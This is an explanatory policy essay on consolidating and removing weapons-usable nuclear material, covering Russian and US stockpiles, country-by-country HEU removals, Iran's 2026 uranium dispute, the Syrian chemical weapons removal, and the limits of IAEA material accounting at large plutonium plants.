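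Not every Russian store should have closed. Podvig warned that merging the big military stores could be counterproductive, because Russia would have to transport hundreds of tons of weapon-grade material. Suppose a store holds 100 tons, and each one-ton shipment has a 0.05 percent chance of ending in theft. Emptying the store would carry a total theft risk of about 5 percent. If closing it removed a risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 50 years to make up for the shipments. Podvig preferred to improve the big stores and separate them from the surrounding closed cities. He thought Russia should focus on clearing research institutes and other small sites, where there is less material to move.

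### What outsiders know about Russia now

Most American-Russian cooperation on nuclear security ended in late 2014. It had paid for better security at most of Russia's research institutes, but in 2009 Podvig questioned whether Russia would maintain the improvements after the assistance stopped.

In March 2016, Bunn and colleagues saw little sign of further consolidation. The number of nuclear weapons sites had stabilized in the United States and Russia. Worldwide, reductions in HEU had slowed sharply since Russia's sales agreement with the United States ended in 2013. Russia had also opened a plant in 2015 to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines plutonium with uranium, and planned to build another reprocessing plant. Both kinds of plant handle plutonium in bulk.

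It is hard to say how many Russian buildings hold weapons-usable material in 2026, because the figure of more than 200 is 14 years old. Russia had never publicly declared how much HEU it had, and even while American specialists were working at its sites, Podvig put the uncertainty in its total stock of weapons-usable material outside warheads at about 300 tons. Outsiders now have less access and cannot assume that the total has fallen.

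### Plutonium for reactor companies

The United States may now send some of its plutonium to new places. It gathered its surplus at a few government sites and has been trying for years to get rid of it. One plan was to turn it into MOX fuel for power reactors, but the first Trump administration canceled that project in 2018, when its expected cost had reached nearly $48 billion, according to Investor.bg's *САЩ ще дават плутоний от ядрени оръжия за гориво на нови АЕЦ*, a Bulgarian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Biden administration instead pursued a plan to dilute the plutonium and bury it deep underground in New Mexico.

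President Trump ordered an end to most of that work in 2025 and told officials to offer the plutonium to reactor developers instead. In October 2025 the Energy Department invited companies to apply for up to 19 metric tons (Wilkins, 2025, *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*). In May 2026 it chose five companies for "advanced negotiations" (Nilsen, 2026, *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*). They are Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE, Standard Nuclear and Oklo, a reactor company whose former chairman, Sam Altman, is OpenAI's chief executive. The negotiations were still under way on June 22, when the department published *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026).

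The plutonium is now at heavily guarded sites in South Carolina, Texas and New Mexico, according to The Insider's *Энергокомпания Okla, в совет директоров которой входил министр энергетики США, получит оружейный*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report. To use it as fuel, companies would need to process it at plants, ship it to their reactors and store the fresh fuel before loading it. Bunn and Harrell had pointed out that even the earlier MOX project would add a fuel plant and several reactors to the list of sites with weapons-usable material. A company that received 1 percent of the 19 tons would have 190 kilograms, or 95 times the Category I threshold.

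Oklo and its European partner newcleo argue that their reactors would dispose of the plutonium by consuming it to generate electricity. According to BIC Magazine's *Oklo selected by DOE for advanced negotiations under Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program*, the reactors would have to meet American requirements for security, safeguards and accounting. Newcleo began preliminary discussions with the NRC in February 2026 about a fuel plant and a reactor. Three Democratic members of Congress object that transferring plutonium to private companies would make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to acquire it, and harder for the United States to discourage other countries from using plutonium as fuel. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wants the government to bury the plutonium instead. He told the Financial Times that he would worry less if he trusted the government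 to impose the right security standards.

The program would reverse some of the consolidation of the past two decades, at least until the reactors had used the fuel. The extent would depend on the number of new sites. One fuel plant next to an existing plutonium store, supplying one or two reactors, would reverse a little of it, while five companies each building a plant and supplying reactors in different places would reverse much more. Companies that have to pay the full cost of Category I security will have a strong reason to share facilities or turn down the plutonium. They will have much less reason to limit the number of sites if the government pays for the guards.

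## Why do governments agree or refuse to give up dangerous material, or to take it in?

Outside the United States and Russia, consolidation has mostly meant persuading governments to send their material away. By early 2012, a US-led program had removed 3,125 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from other countries. Bunn and colleagues report that 20 countries had cleared their territory of weapons-usable material by then, and 30 by March 2016. Another 27 still had some, including nine states with nuclear weapons. Argentina, Indonesia and Poland gave up their HEU later in 2016, Ghana in 2017, Nigeria in 2018 and Venezuela in 2026, bringing the total to about 36.

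NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the removals, puts the total since 1996 at more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium (NNSA 2026). This includes material whose disposal the agency only confirmed. According to Bunn and colleagues, NNSA often counts about 1,350 kilograms of HEU that Britain and Japan blended down without American support. If the total still includes that HEU, the United States has helped to remove about 6,000 kilograms.

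Removals were fastest between 2009 and 2013, at more than 300 kilograms a year, and fell to about 140 kilograms a year in 2014 and 2015. The Nuclear Security Summits probably explain part of the earlier pace, because they gave leaders a deadline for having something to announce. Belgium and Italy, for example, sent material away in the run-up to the 2014 summit.

### No treaty requires it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them, but does not limit how much HEU they may have under safeguards. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A government that declares its HEU and lets the IAEA inspect it can therefore keep it indefinitely.

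Later statements have included further requests but no requirements. In 2009 the UN Security Council called on all states to minimize civilian use of HEU "to the greatest extent that is technically and economically feasible", and left each state to judge what was feasible. The Council can also issue binding orders. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to hand over its weapons-usable material to the IAEA for removal, although it did so just after Iraq had lost a war.

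In most other cases the United States has had to ask. Much of the HEU in the world's research reactors originally came from the United States or the Soviet Union, so the obvious place to send it is the country that supplied it. By 2015 all the Russian-origin HEU had left 11 countries, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. The United States also helps reactors and producers of medical isotopes switch to LEU so that they can keep working without HEU.

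Bunn and Harrell wanted the United States to go further and buy HEU from any country willing to sell, at around $25,000 per kilogram for weapon-grade material. At that price, a country would receive $5 million for 200 kilograms. That might persuade a laboratory director, but presidents have usually wanted something other than money.

### What Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Japan got in return

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Kazakhstan inherited about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, left over from a program to make submarine fuel. The new state had no use for it and little money to guard it. Kazakh officials told the American embassy about the uranium in 1993, and President Nursultan Nazarbayev agreed to let the United States take it. An American team spent several weeks packing it in secret and flew it to Tennessee in November 1994. Kazakhstan reportedly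 received about $25 million in cash and aid. It also gained goodwill from the United States, whose investment and diplomatic support it wanted. Nazarbayev could decide quickly because few people knew about the material and hardly anyone depended on it.

Some people in Ukraine wanted to keep its HEU, especially at a physics institute in Kharkiv that had resisted earlier requests to give it up. President Viktor Yanukovych overruled them. Soon after taking office, he promised at the 2010 summit to remove all of it within two years, which gave him an early diplomatic success. The United States agreed to supply LEU and build a new research facility in Kharkiv that would produce neutrons without HEU. The last HEU left in March 2012. Russian shelling repeatedly hit the Kharkiv facility in 2022, when it contained only LEU.

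In 2012 Bunn and Harrell were still urging Japan to close or convert its Fast Critical Assembly, a research facility with hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government promised in 2014 to give up the material, and Japan sent 215 kilograms of HEU and 331 kilograms of plutonium to the United States in 2016. In return, the United States agreed to help find new research for the facility. Japan also had a reputation to protect, because other governments were worried about its plans to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Giving up 331 kilograms did not affect those plans, and Japan still had about 10 tons of separated plutonium on its territory.

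The agreement led to others. Japan promised in 2016 to clear a second research facility, at Kyoto University, and has since sent its 45 kilograms of HEU to the United States, according to NNSA. In May 2026 the United States announced that 1.7 tons of high-assay LEU (uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent) had arrived from Japan. Nuclear News' *NNSA receives largest-ever HALEU shipment from Japan for use by U.S. industry* (2026) includes a photograph of workers packing it at the Fast Critical Assembly. American reactor companies want this kind of fuel, so the United States now has a commercial reason to take it.

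The removal of Venezuela's uranium shows that a long delay may have little to do with technical difficulty. The country's only research reactor finished its work in 1991, but uranium that nobody needed stayed there for another 35 years. NNSA reports that a joint team removed 13.5 kilograms of uranium in 2026, less than six weeks after first visiting the site. American forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro that January, and the remaining government had strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. Other countries are unlikely to regard this as a model of voluntary removal.

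### How Libya and Belarus used their material as leverage

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons program in 2003 and let the United States and Britain remove much of its equipment. By November 2009 it had only one shipment of highly enriched uranium left, 5.2 kilograms in spent research reactor fuel. A Russian aircraft arrived to collect the fuel, but the Libyan government refused to release it and the plane left empty. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told American diplomats that Libya had not received the military cooperation and other benefits it expected for giving up its weapons program. The fuel sat in its transport containers for a month before the government let it leave.

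Libya held up its last shipment of nuclear fuel mainly to get Washington's attention. It had already given up nearly everything else the United States wanted, so it had few other ways to do this. When material is removed in stages, the holder can stop at any point and ask for more. Kazakhstan's uranium was removed in a single operation, so there was no time to reconsider between shipments.

Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and North Korea's government said that Libya had been tricked into disarming. A few kilograms of spent fuel would not have kept him in power, but other governments may still conclude that a country loses protection when it gives up its nuclear program.

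A dispute unrelated to nuclear material kept Belarus from giving up all its HEU. In early December 2010, its government promised to do so by the 2012 summit in exchange for American technical help and an invitation to the summit. Some of the material had already gone to Russia. Later that month, President Alexander Lukashenko's police beat and arrested protesters after a disputed election. The United States imposed sanctions, and in August 2011 Belarus suspended the agreement in response. Bunn and Harrell urged the United States and Russia to persuade Belarus to return to its promise, but Belarus had not cleared its territory of HEU by 2016.

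Washington could hardly have ignored the crackdown to get the uranium. But Lukashenko made the decisions himself and had little else the United States wanted, so stopping the shipments was an easy way to retaliate. Removal agreements with governments like his may need to be finished quickly, before relations get worse.

### South Africa's disarmament argument

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the program. In 2011 President Obama asked President Jacob Zuma to have it turned into reactor fuel with American help. Zuma refused, and his successors have kept the material too.

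South African governments regard the request as unfair. They point out that the treaty was a bargain in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons, the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament, and everyone kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. South Africa did more than the treaty required of any other country by destroying weapons it had built. The nuclear powers have kept thousands of weapons and most of the world's HEU, yet they ask South Africa, which has kept its side of the bargain, to give up a legal, safeguarded stock. South African governments also argue that such requests add a new obligation for countries without weapons, divide the world into states that can be trusted with HEU and states that cannot, and distract from the weapons themselves, which they consider the greatest nuclear danger.

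Officials have also said that the HEU is valuable. South Africa enriched it at its own expense and has used it to make medical isotopes, which it sells abroad.

South Africa is right that the nuclear powers have most of the material and that the summits left military stocks largely alone. Its commercial argument is weaker, because it has converted its research reactor to low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuel and learned to make isotopes with LEU. Its appeal to safeguards also doesn't address the American concern about theft, since its highly enriched uranium could be worth stealing even if South Africa is entirely right about the treaty.

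A better offer might therefore have to include commitments on American and Russian stocks. Bunn and Harrell wanted those two countries to cut their arsenals to about 1,000 weapons each and put the surplus material in monitored storage. They proposed this for other reasons, but it would make South Africa's objection harder to sustain, which a higher price for the HEU probably would not do.

### Iran's uranium in late 2026

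The dispute over Iran's enriched uranium is mainly about what the government might do with it, and less about theft. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before Israel and the United States bombed three major nuclear sites in June 2025. That uranium contained about 265 kilograms of U-235, more than 50 times the Category I threshold. Inspectors have not been able to check how much survived or where it is.

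Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six major powers, Iran sent about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium and relief from sanctions. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. This gave Iran's leaders good reason to doubt that the benefits of another export deal would last. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent.

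In 2026 Iran and the United States have mostly argued about whether to dilute the uranium inside Iran or ship it abroad. In February the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said Iran could dilute its 60 percent enriched uranium if sanctions were lifted, according to The Yeshiva World's *Iran Signals Willingness to Dilute Enriched Uranium in Exchange for Sanctions Relief*. Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, then said Iran had agreed to dilute its stock to the natural level of enrichment and turn it irreversibly into fuel. The United States was demanding that Iran ship all of it abroad, according to Report's *Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026). American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28.

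Diluted uranium can be enriched again. If Iran blended its 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium with natural uranium until it reached 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal, it would have about 8.8 tons of low-enriched uranium. The deal allowed it only about 200 kilograms. Most of the work of producing weapon-grade uranium goes into the early stages of enrichment, so this stockpile would give Iran a considerable head start if it had enough working centrifuges. Diluting the uranium to the natural level or exporting it would remove that head start.

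In June the United States accepted the dilution of enriched uranium inside Iran as a minimum. The Islamabad memorandum, which was supposed to end the war, called for "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision (quoted in DeCamp 2026, *MoU Released by the US Says Enriched Uranium Will Be Downblended*). It would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Negotiators had 60 days to work out the rest.

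Iran's supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, approved the memorandum despite what he called reservations in principle. Parts of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organization, opposed freezing enrichment levels and letting inspectors into the damaged sites, according to *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026). Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in an interview that fighting resumed 15 days later, according to a summary in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. He asked what the point of an agreement was if the other side violated it two months later.

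Iran may have been willing to go further in September. *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (The National, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Iran had offered to dilute the 60 percent uranium and then transfer it to a third party. But Iran wanted the United States to lift its naval blockade and release frozen money before Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route, while the United States wanted the strait open first. Nuclear negotiations would come only after that.

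By November Iranian officials were publicly ruling out any transfer. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" and had told Russia so. He said Iran planned to use the fuel in nuclear-powered ships and submarines it was designing, according to the Russian magazine Profil. Standard safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for naval reactors, under arrangements made with the IAEA. But Iran has no nuclear-powered vessels, so the plan looks more like a justification for keeping the uranium than an immediate need for it.

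Russia's offer to take the uranium remains open, according to the Vietnamese report *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo về vũ khí* (Báo Mới). The report adds that a committee of the Supreme National Security Council reviews draft agreements before the full council decides. Rezaei is also the supreme leader's representative on that council, so his refusal matters more than a spokesman's would.

Pakistan and Qatar reportedly proposed a compromise in early November. Iran would dilute its 60 percent uranium, perhaps with another country's help, and let inspectors return. In return, it could enrich to 3.67 percent and would recover $6 billion to $9 billion in frozen funds. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) attributes these terms to a Saudi channel that cited unnamed sources, and neither government has adopted them publicly.

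On November 12 Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, to concentrate on domestic matters. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran probably stores the uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran could be moving some of the uranium toward an enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited. At an IAEA board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

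Araghchi has left some room for dilution. In an interview published on November 21, he said "a formula can be found" for the stock, but that it would not leave the country and Iran would use it according to its needs (JNS, *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*). Washington still wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate the stock and not resume enrichment. On November 30, Rezaei said he had not answered Vance's offer of talks because Vance had signed the last agreement and Trump had torn it up (TASS, *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal*).

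At the end of November 2026, the two governments had no agreed plan to move or dilute the uranium. Dilution inside Iran under inspection is the option closest to what both have accepted at some point this year, but inspectors would first have to find out how much uranium there is.

### South Carolina's plutonium

Someone also has to take the material that is removed, and people living near the destination may have had no say in the agreement. In the United States, much of the dispute has been over the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the federal government planned to turn surplus plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel.

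In 2002, Governor Jim Hodges feared that the plutonium would never leave his state. He sued to stop the shipments and threatened to lie down in front of the trucks. The courts ruled against him, but Congress passed a law requiring the Energy Department to remove plutonium from the state or pay up to $100 million a year if it missed its targets for making fuel.

The department missed the targets, and South Carolina sued in 2016. A federal judge ordered the department to remove one ton of plutonium within two years, and it secretly sent half a ton of it to Nevada. Nevada sued to stop the shipment and learned in January 2019 that the plutonium had already arrived. In 2020 the department paid South Carolina $600 million to settle its claims and got until 2037 to remove the remaining 9.5 tons. That is about $63,000 per kilogram, more than twice what Bunn and Harrell would have paid for weapon-grade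 HEU.

South Carolina's leaders had welcomed the jobs the fuel plant would bring, but they objected to the state becoming a permanent store after the plant failed. When the plutonium from Japan's Fast Critical Assembly was on its way in 2016, Governor Nikki Haley asked the Energy Department to stop the shipment or send it elsewhere, but it went to Savannah River anyway. A foreign government deciding whether to host material could have refused, and might have considered South Carolina's experience first.

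### Kazakhstan's fuel bank

Kazakhstan volunteered to host a reserve of uranium that belongs to the IAEA. The reserve was meant to reassure countries with nuclear power that they could still get fuel if a supplier cut them off for political reasons, so they would have less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million if governments contributed another $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010.

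The bank opened in 2017 at the Ulba plant, from which the United States had removed HEU 23 years earlier. By the end of 2019 it held 90 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the chemical form used in enrichment, containing less than 5 percent U-235. This is enough to fuel one large power reactor. A country can buy from the bank only if it cannot get fuel on the commercial market and has complied with its safeguards obligations.

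Under Kazakhstan's 2015 host state agreement with the IAEA, the IAEA owns the uranium in the bank and decides who may buy it, while Kazakhstan guards it and pays for its storage. The agreement also protects the IAEA's property from seizure. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed a transit agreement with Russia, and it later arranged a route through China. Without such arrangements, a neighboring country could have made the bank useless by closing its border.

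Kazakhstan had several reasons to host the IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium. It is the world's largest uranium producer, its state company sold the IAEA some of the fuel, and Nazarbayev wanted the country to be known for nonproliferation. The fuel is much less dangerous than plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA is supposed to sell it when a country needs it. Kazakhstan's consent is therefore weak evidence of whether any country would accept a foreign stock of plutonium with no date for its removal.

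### When a treaty forbids the move

A transfer may face legal obstacles even when both the holder and the host are willing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states transfer HEU and plutonium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, but it prohibits states without nuclear weapons from receiving warheads. When Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s, they could legally send the warheads to Russia but not to a neutral country for safekeeping.

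The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. It requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and never to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone". The drafters wanted to stop these weapons from spreading, so each country normally has to destroy its stock on its own territory.

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Bashar al-Assad's government. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its weapons. Building destruction plants in Syria would have been slow and dangerous because of the civil war, but the convention Syria had just joined prohibited sending the chemicals abroad.

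The solution was an exception for Syria. On September 27 the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, set a timetable for destroying the stock. The same night, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which authorized other countries to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons. This mattered because obligations under the UN Charter take precedence over those under other treaties. In November the OPCW approved a detailed plan to destroy the most dangerous chemicals outside Syria.

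The plan still needed a country to host the work. Norway had already declined an American request, saying it did not have the time or facilities. Washington then asked Albania, a NATO ally that had destroyed its own small stock of chemical weapons in 2007. Thousands of Albanians protested, and on November 15 Prime Minister Edi Rama refused. His government had recently come to power after promising to ban waste imports.

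The United States decided to neutralize the chemicals at sea, where it did not need a host state. It fitted the *Cape Ray*, an American cargo ship, with equipment that could do this by mixing them with water and other substances. Danish and Norwegian ships collected the chemicals from a Syrian port between January and June 2014, after the original deadlines had passed. Italy allowed the most dangerous ones to be transferred between ships in one of its ports. By August the crew of the *Cape Ray* had neutralized about 600 tons in the Mediterranean.

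Several countries accepted parts of the job that were easier to defend at home. Finland and Germany took the liquid waste from the ship, and plants in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed other chemicals. In all, about 1,300 tons left Syria or were destroyed there. The Security Council and the OPCW used the same kind of exception in 2016 to move Libya's remaining chemical stocks to Germany.

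The operation could remove only what Syria had declared. OPCW experts soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and international investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors visit sites he had not declared. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical weapons program, while Assad had originally declared about two dozen.

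## Is nuclear material easier to verify in fewer places?

When a government gathers its plutonium or highly enriched uranium in fewer places, other governments may want to check that all of it is there and none leaves. Fewer stores make this easier, because stored material is in containers that inspectors can seal and count, but fewer processing plants can make it harder, because measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. Inspectors can't tell from the declared stock alone whether more material exists elsewhere.

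### Sealed containers in a store

Plutonium in storage stays in closed, numbered containers, so inspectors can use item accounting. They measure the contents of each container once, attach a seal that nobody can remove without leaving traces, and check the number and the seal on later visits. Cameras record anyone who moves a container between visits. The count should match the records exactly, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and measurement error can't explain a missing container.

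Suppose a country has 1,000 containers of plutonium in ten stores, and inspectors visit each store once a month, making 120 visits a year. If the country moves all the containers to one store, they make 12. Each visit takes longer because inspectors must account for all 1,000 containers, but they have fewer doors to seal, fewer cameras to maintain and less traveling to do. NTI's *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022) attributes the IAEA's growing workload to increases in both the amount of material and the number of facilities.

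A single store also makes it harder to cheat by moving containers around. If inspectors count ten stores on different days, a government that has taken a container from one store could borrow a replacement from another and return it before the inspectors count that store. Inspectors can prevent this by counting every store at about the same time, but that takes more people than visiting them one by one. Inspectors made near-simultaneous counts in South Africa in August 1992, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

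These gains shrink if the central store regularly sends material out, because inspectors then have to check each container that leaves and follow it to its destination.

### Plutonium in liquids and powders

Reprocessing plants handle plutonium dissolved in acid, and fuel fabrication plants handle it as a powder. Operators can't count a liquid or powder item by item, so they weigh and sample it as it enters and leaves. This method, called bulk accounting, normally leaves some material unaccounted for (MUF).

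The IAEA judges these discrepancies against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need to make a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month, or within three months if the material is in spent fuel (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

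Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. The standard error, the typical size of a chance discrepancy, is 80 kilograms, or ten times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years, they have to set the alarm threshold for material unaccounted for (MUF) at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms.

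With that threshold, they would detect a real loss of 132 kilograms only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To detect a loss 95 percent of the time, they need it to be another 1.645 standard errors larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore:

3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 = 263 kilograms

This is about 33 significant quantities. If the government took only 8 kilograms, the alarm would go off in about 6 percent of years, compared with 5 percent if it took nothing.

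Real plants have had problems that this calculation leaves out. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the inside of the equipment, and the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator's instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning out and replacing equipment cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

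### If several plants share the work

Now suppose the country divides the 8,000 kilograms equally among n plants, each of which still measures its plutonium to within 1 percent. If the plants' errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel. The standard error for the whole country then falls from 80 kilograms to 80/√n kilograms.

| Number of plants | Standard error at each plant | Smallest loss reliably detected at one plant | Smallest loss reliably detected across all plants |
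|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 kg | 263 kg | 263 kg |
| 4 | 20 kg | 66 kg | 132 kg |
| 10 | 8 kg | 26 kg | 83 kg |
| 40 | 2 kg | 7 kg | 42 kg |

Splitting the work therefore makes diversion easier to detect, but even with 40 plants, a government could still take several significant quantities a year by removing a little from each. Thieves would also have 40 sites to target. If inspectors tested each plant separately with the same 5 percent false alarm rate, they would have an average of two false alarms a year.

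The calculation also depends heavily on the errors being independent. If every plant calibrates its instruments against the same faulty standard, the errors all go in the same direction and add up to 80 kilograms, just as they would in a single plant. One large plant could get much of the benefit of splitting by running four production lines with separate instruments. Inspectors would then have four accounts to check but only one site to visit. However, it would be difficult to keep the errors independent when the lines share a building, a laboratory and staff.

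Handling less plutonium works better than either. Halving the flow through a single plant cuts its standard error to 40 kilograms, the same reduction as dividing the original flow among four plants. If a country stops separating and processing plutonium altogether, inspectors only have to count containers.

### The argument over Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a similar calculation for Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan designed to reprocess 800 tons of spent fuel a year. Lyman reports that Miller found annual accounting could reliably detect only a loss of 246 kilograms or more, which implies a flow of about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goal at a plant of this size. He used a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent, which the IAEA still expected at reprocessing plants in 2001.

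The IAEA's side has not really disputed that annual accounting is too weak. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, acknowledges that standard accounting "would not be sufficient" for confident, timely detection at four large plutonium plants on one Japanese site. The agency responds by adding other measures.

One option is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator compares recorded and measured plutonium every few weeks instead of once a year. In the example above, the plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, so a monthly comparison could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms. A weekly comparison could detect a loss of 5 kilograms, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller likewise found that weekly comparisons could catch a sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But Lyman says that emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week,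 so the operator has to measure the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods* called for monthly comparisons at Rokkasho.

Measuring material in a running plant introduces new errors. If the tanks and pipes hold 500 kilograms and the operator can measure that only to within 2 percent, the measurements at the start and end of the month each add an error of 10 kilograms. The smallest loss that a monthly comparison can reliably detect then rises from 22 to 51 kilograms.

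A government could also take 1 kilogram a week, too little to show up in any single comparison. Statisticians can look for this by adding up the results over many weeks. But if the instruments are off by the same proportion every week, the errors add up as well, and after a year inspectors are back to an error of about 80 kilograms.

Experience at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, was not encouraging. In 2001 its operator and European inspectors described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A broken pipe later leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, releasing liquid that contained an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium. The goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms within one month. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, and the accounting staff found the first signs of the loss before any safety alarm revealed it.

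Another answer, from the Japanese government, is that inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance, according to CNIC's *Data*, a page published by a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power. A thief who takes 8 kilograms still has to get it past the cameras, however large the plant's measurement error is. Inspectors can also track the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the tanks, a method that JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, describes. They may then see a sudden drop in a tank even if measurement error would hide it in the annual accounts.

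These measures make diversion much riskier, but they cannot explain a large MUF. If 50 kilograms are missing and no camera recorded anything unusual, the plutonium may be stuck in the equipment, or somebody may have taken it out by a route no camera covered. Lyman had not seen anyone claim that the system at Rokkasho would meet the IAEA's detection goals. He also quotes its designers as saying that full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator was the most important factor in their success, but a government that planned to divert plutonium would have strong reason not to cooperate.

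Still, the error calculation leaves out one advantage of a single large plant. Inspectors can be there permanently and install equipment designed for that plant, which would be much harder at ten sites. This may make the plant easier to monitor, despite the greater difficulty of measuring its plutonium.

### Why a full safe does not prove that nothing is missing

When its safeguards agreement began in September 1991, South Africa had already melted down the highly enriched uranium (HEU) from its old weapons and put it in a safe. The next month it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning that it had ever had a weapons program. Inspectors could weigh the HEU in the safe, but to check whether there was more somewhere else, they had to find out how much the country had made.

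One method was to compare the U-235 that entered the enrichment plants with the U-235 that left them in enriched and depleted uranium. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported that the figures did not match at either plant. A possible reason was that managers at the older plant, which had made the HEU, had not measured the depleted uranium carefully because it was worth so little. There was so much depleted uranium that a small percentage error in measuring it could leave a lot of U-235 unaccounted for.

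The inspectors therefore estimated how much HEU the older plant could have produced. They used records of its electricity consumption, operating equipment, inputs and outputs. Safeguards rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but it had kept many going back about 15. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, describes inspectors reconstructing the plant's operations with hand calculators. The FBI and agencies in other countries dated samples of the records to check that they were genuine. The inspector who estimated the HEU output told PNNL that he did not know the declared amount until he had given his own figure.

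President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons program in March 1993. That September the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output was consistent with the HEU South Africa had declared. By then the agency had carried out more than 150 inspections but had not resolved the discrepancy at the second plant, which made LEU. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the agency did not include South Africa among the countries where it was satisfied that all nuclear material was in peaceful use until its 2010 safeguards statement. One reason for the delay was that South Africa did not adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement the IAEA requires for this conclusion, until 2002.

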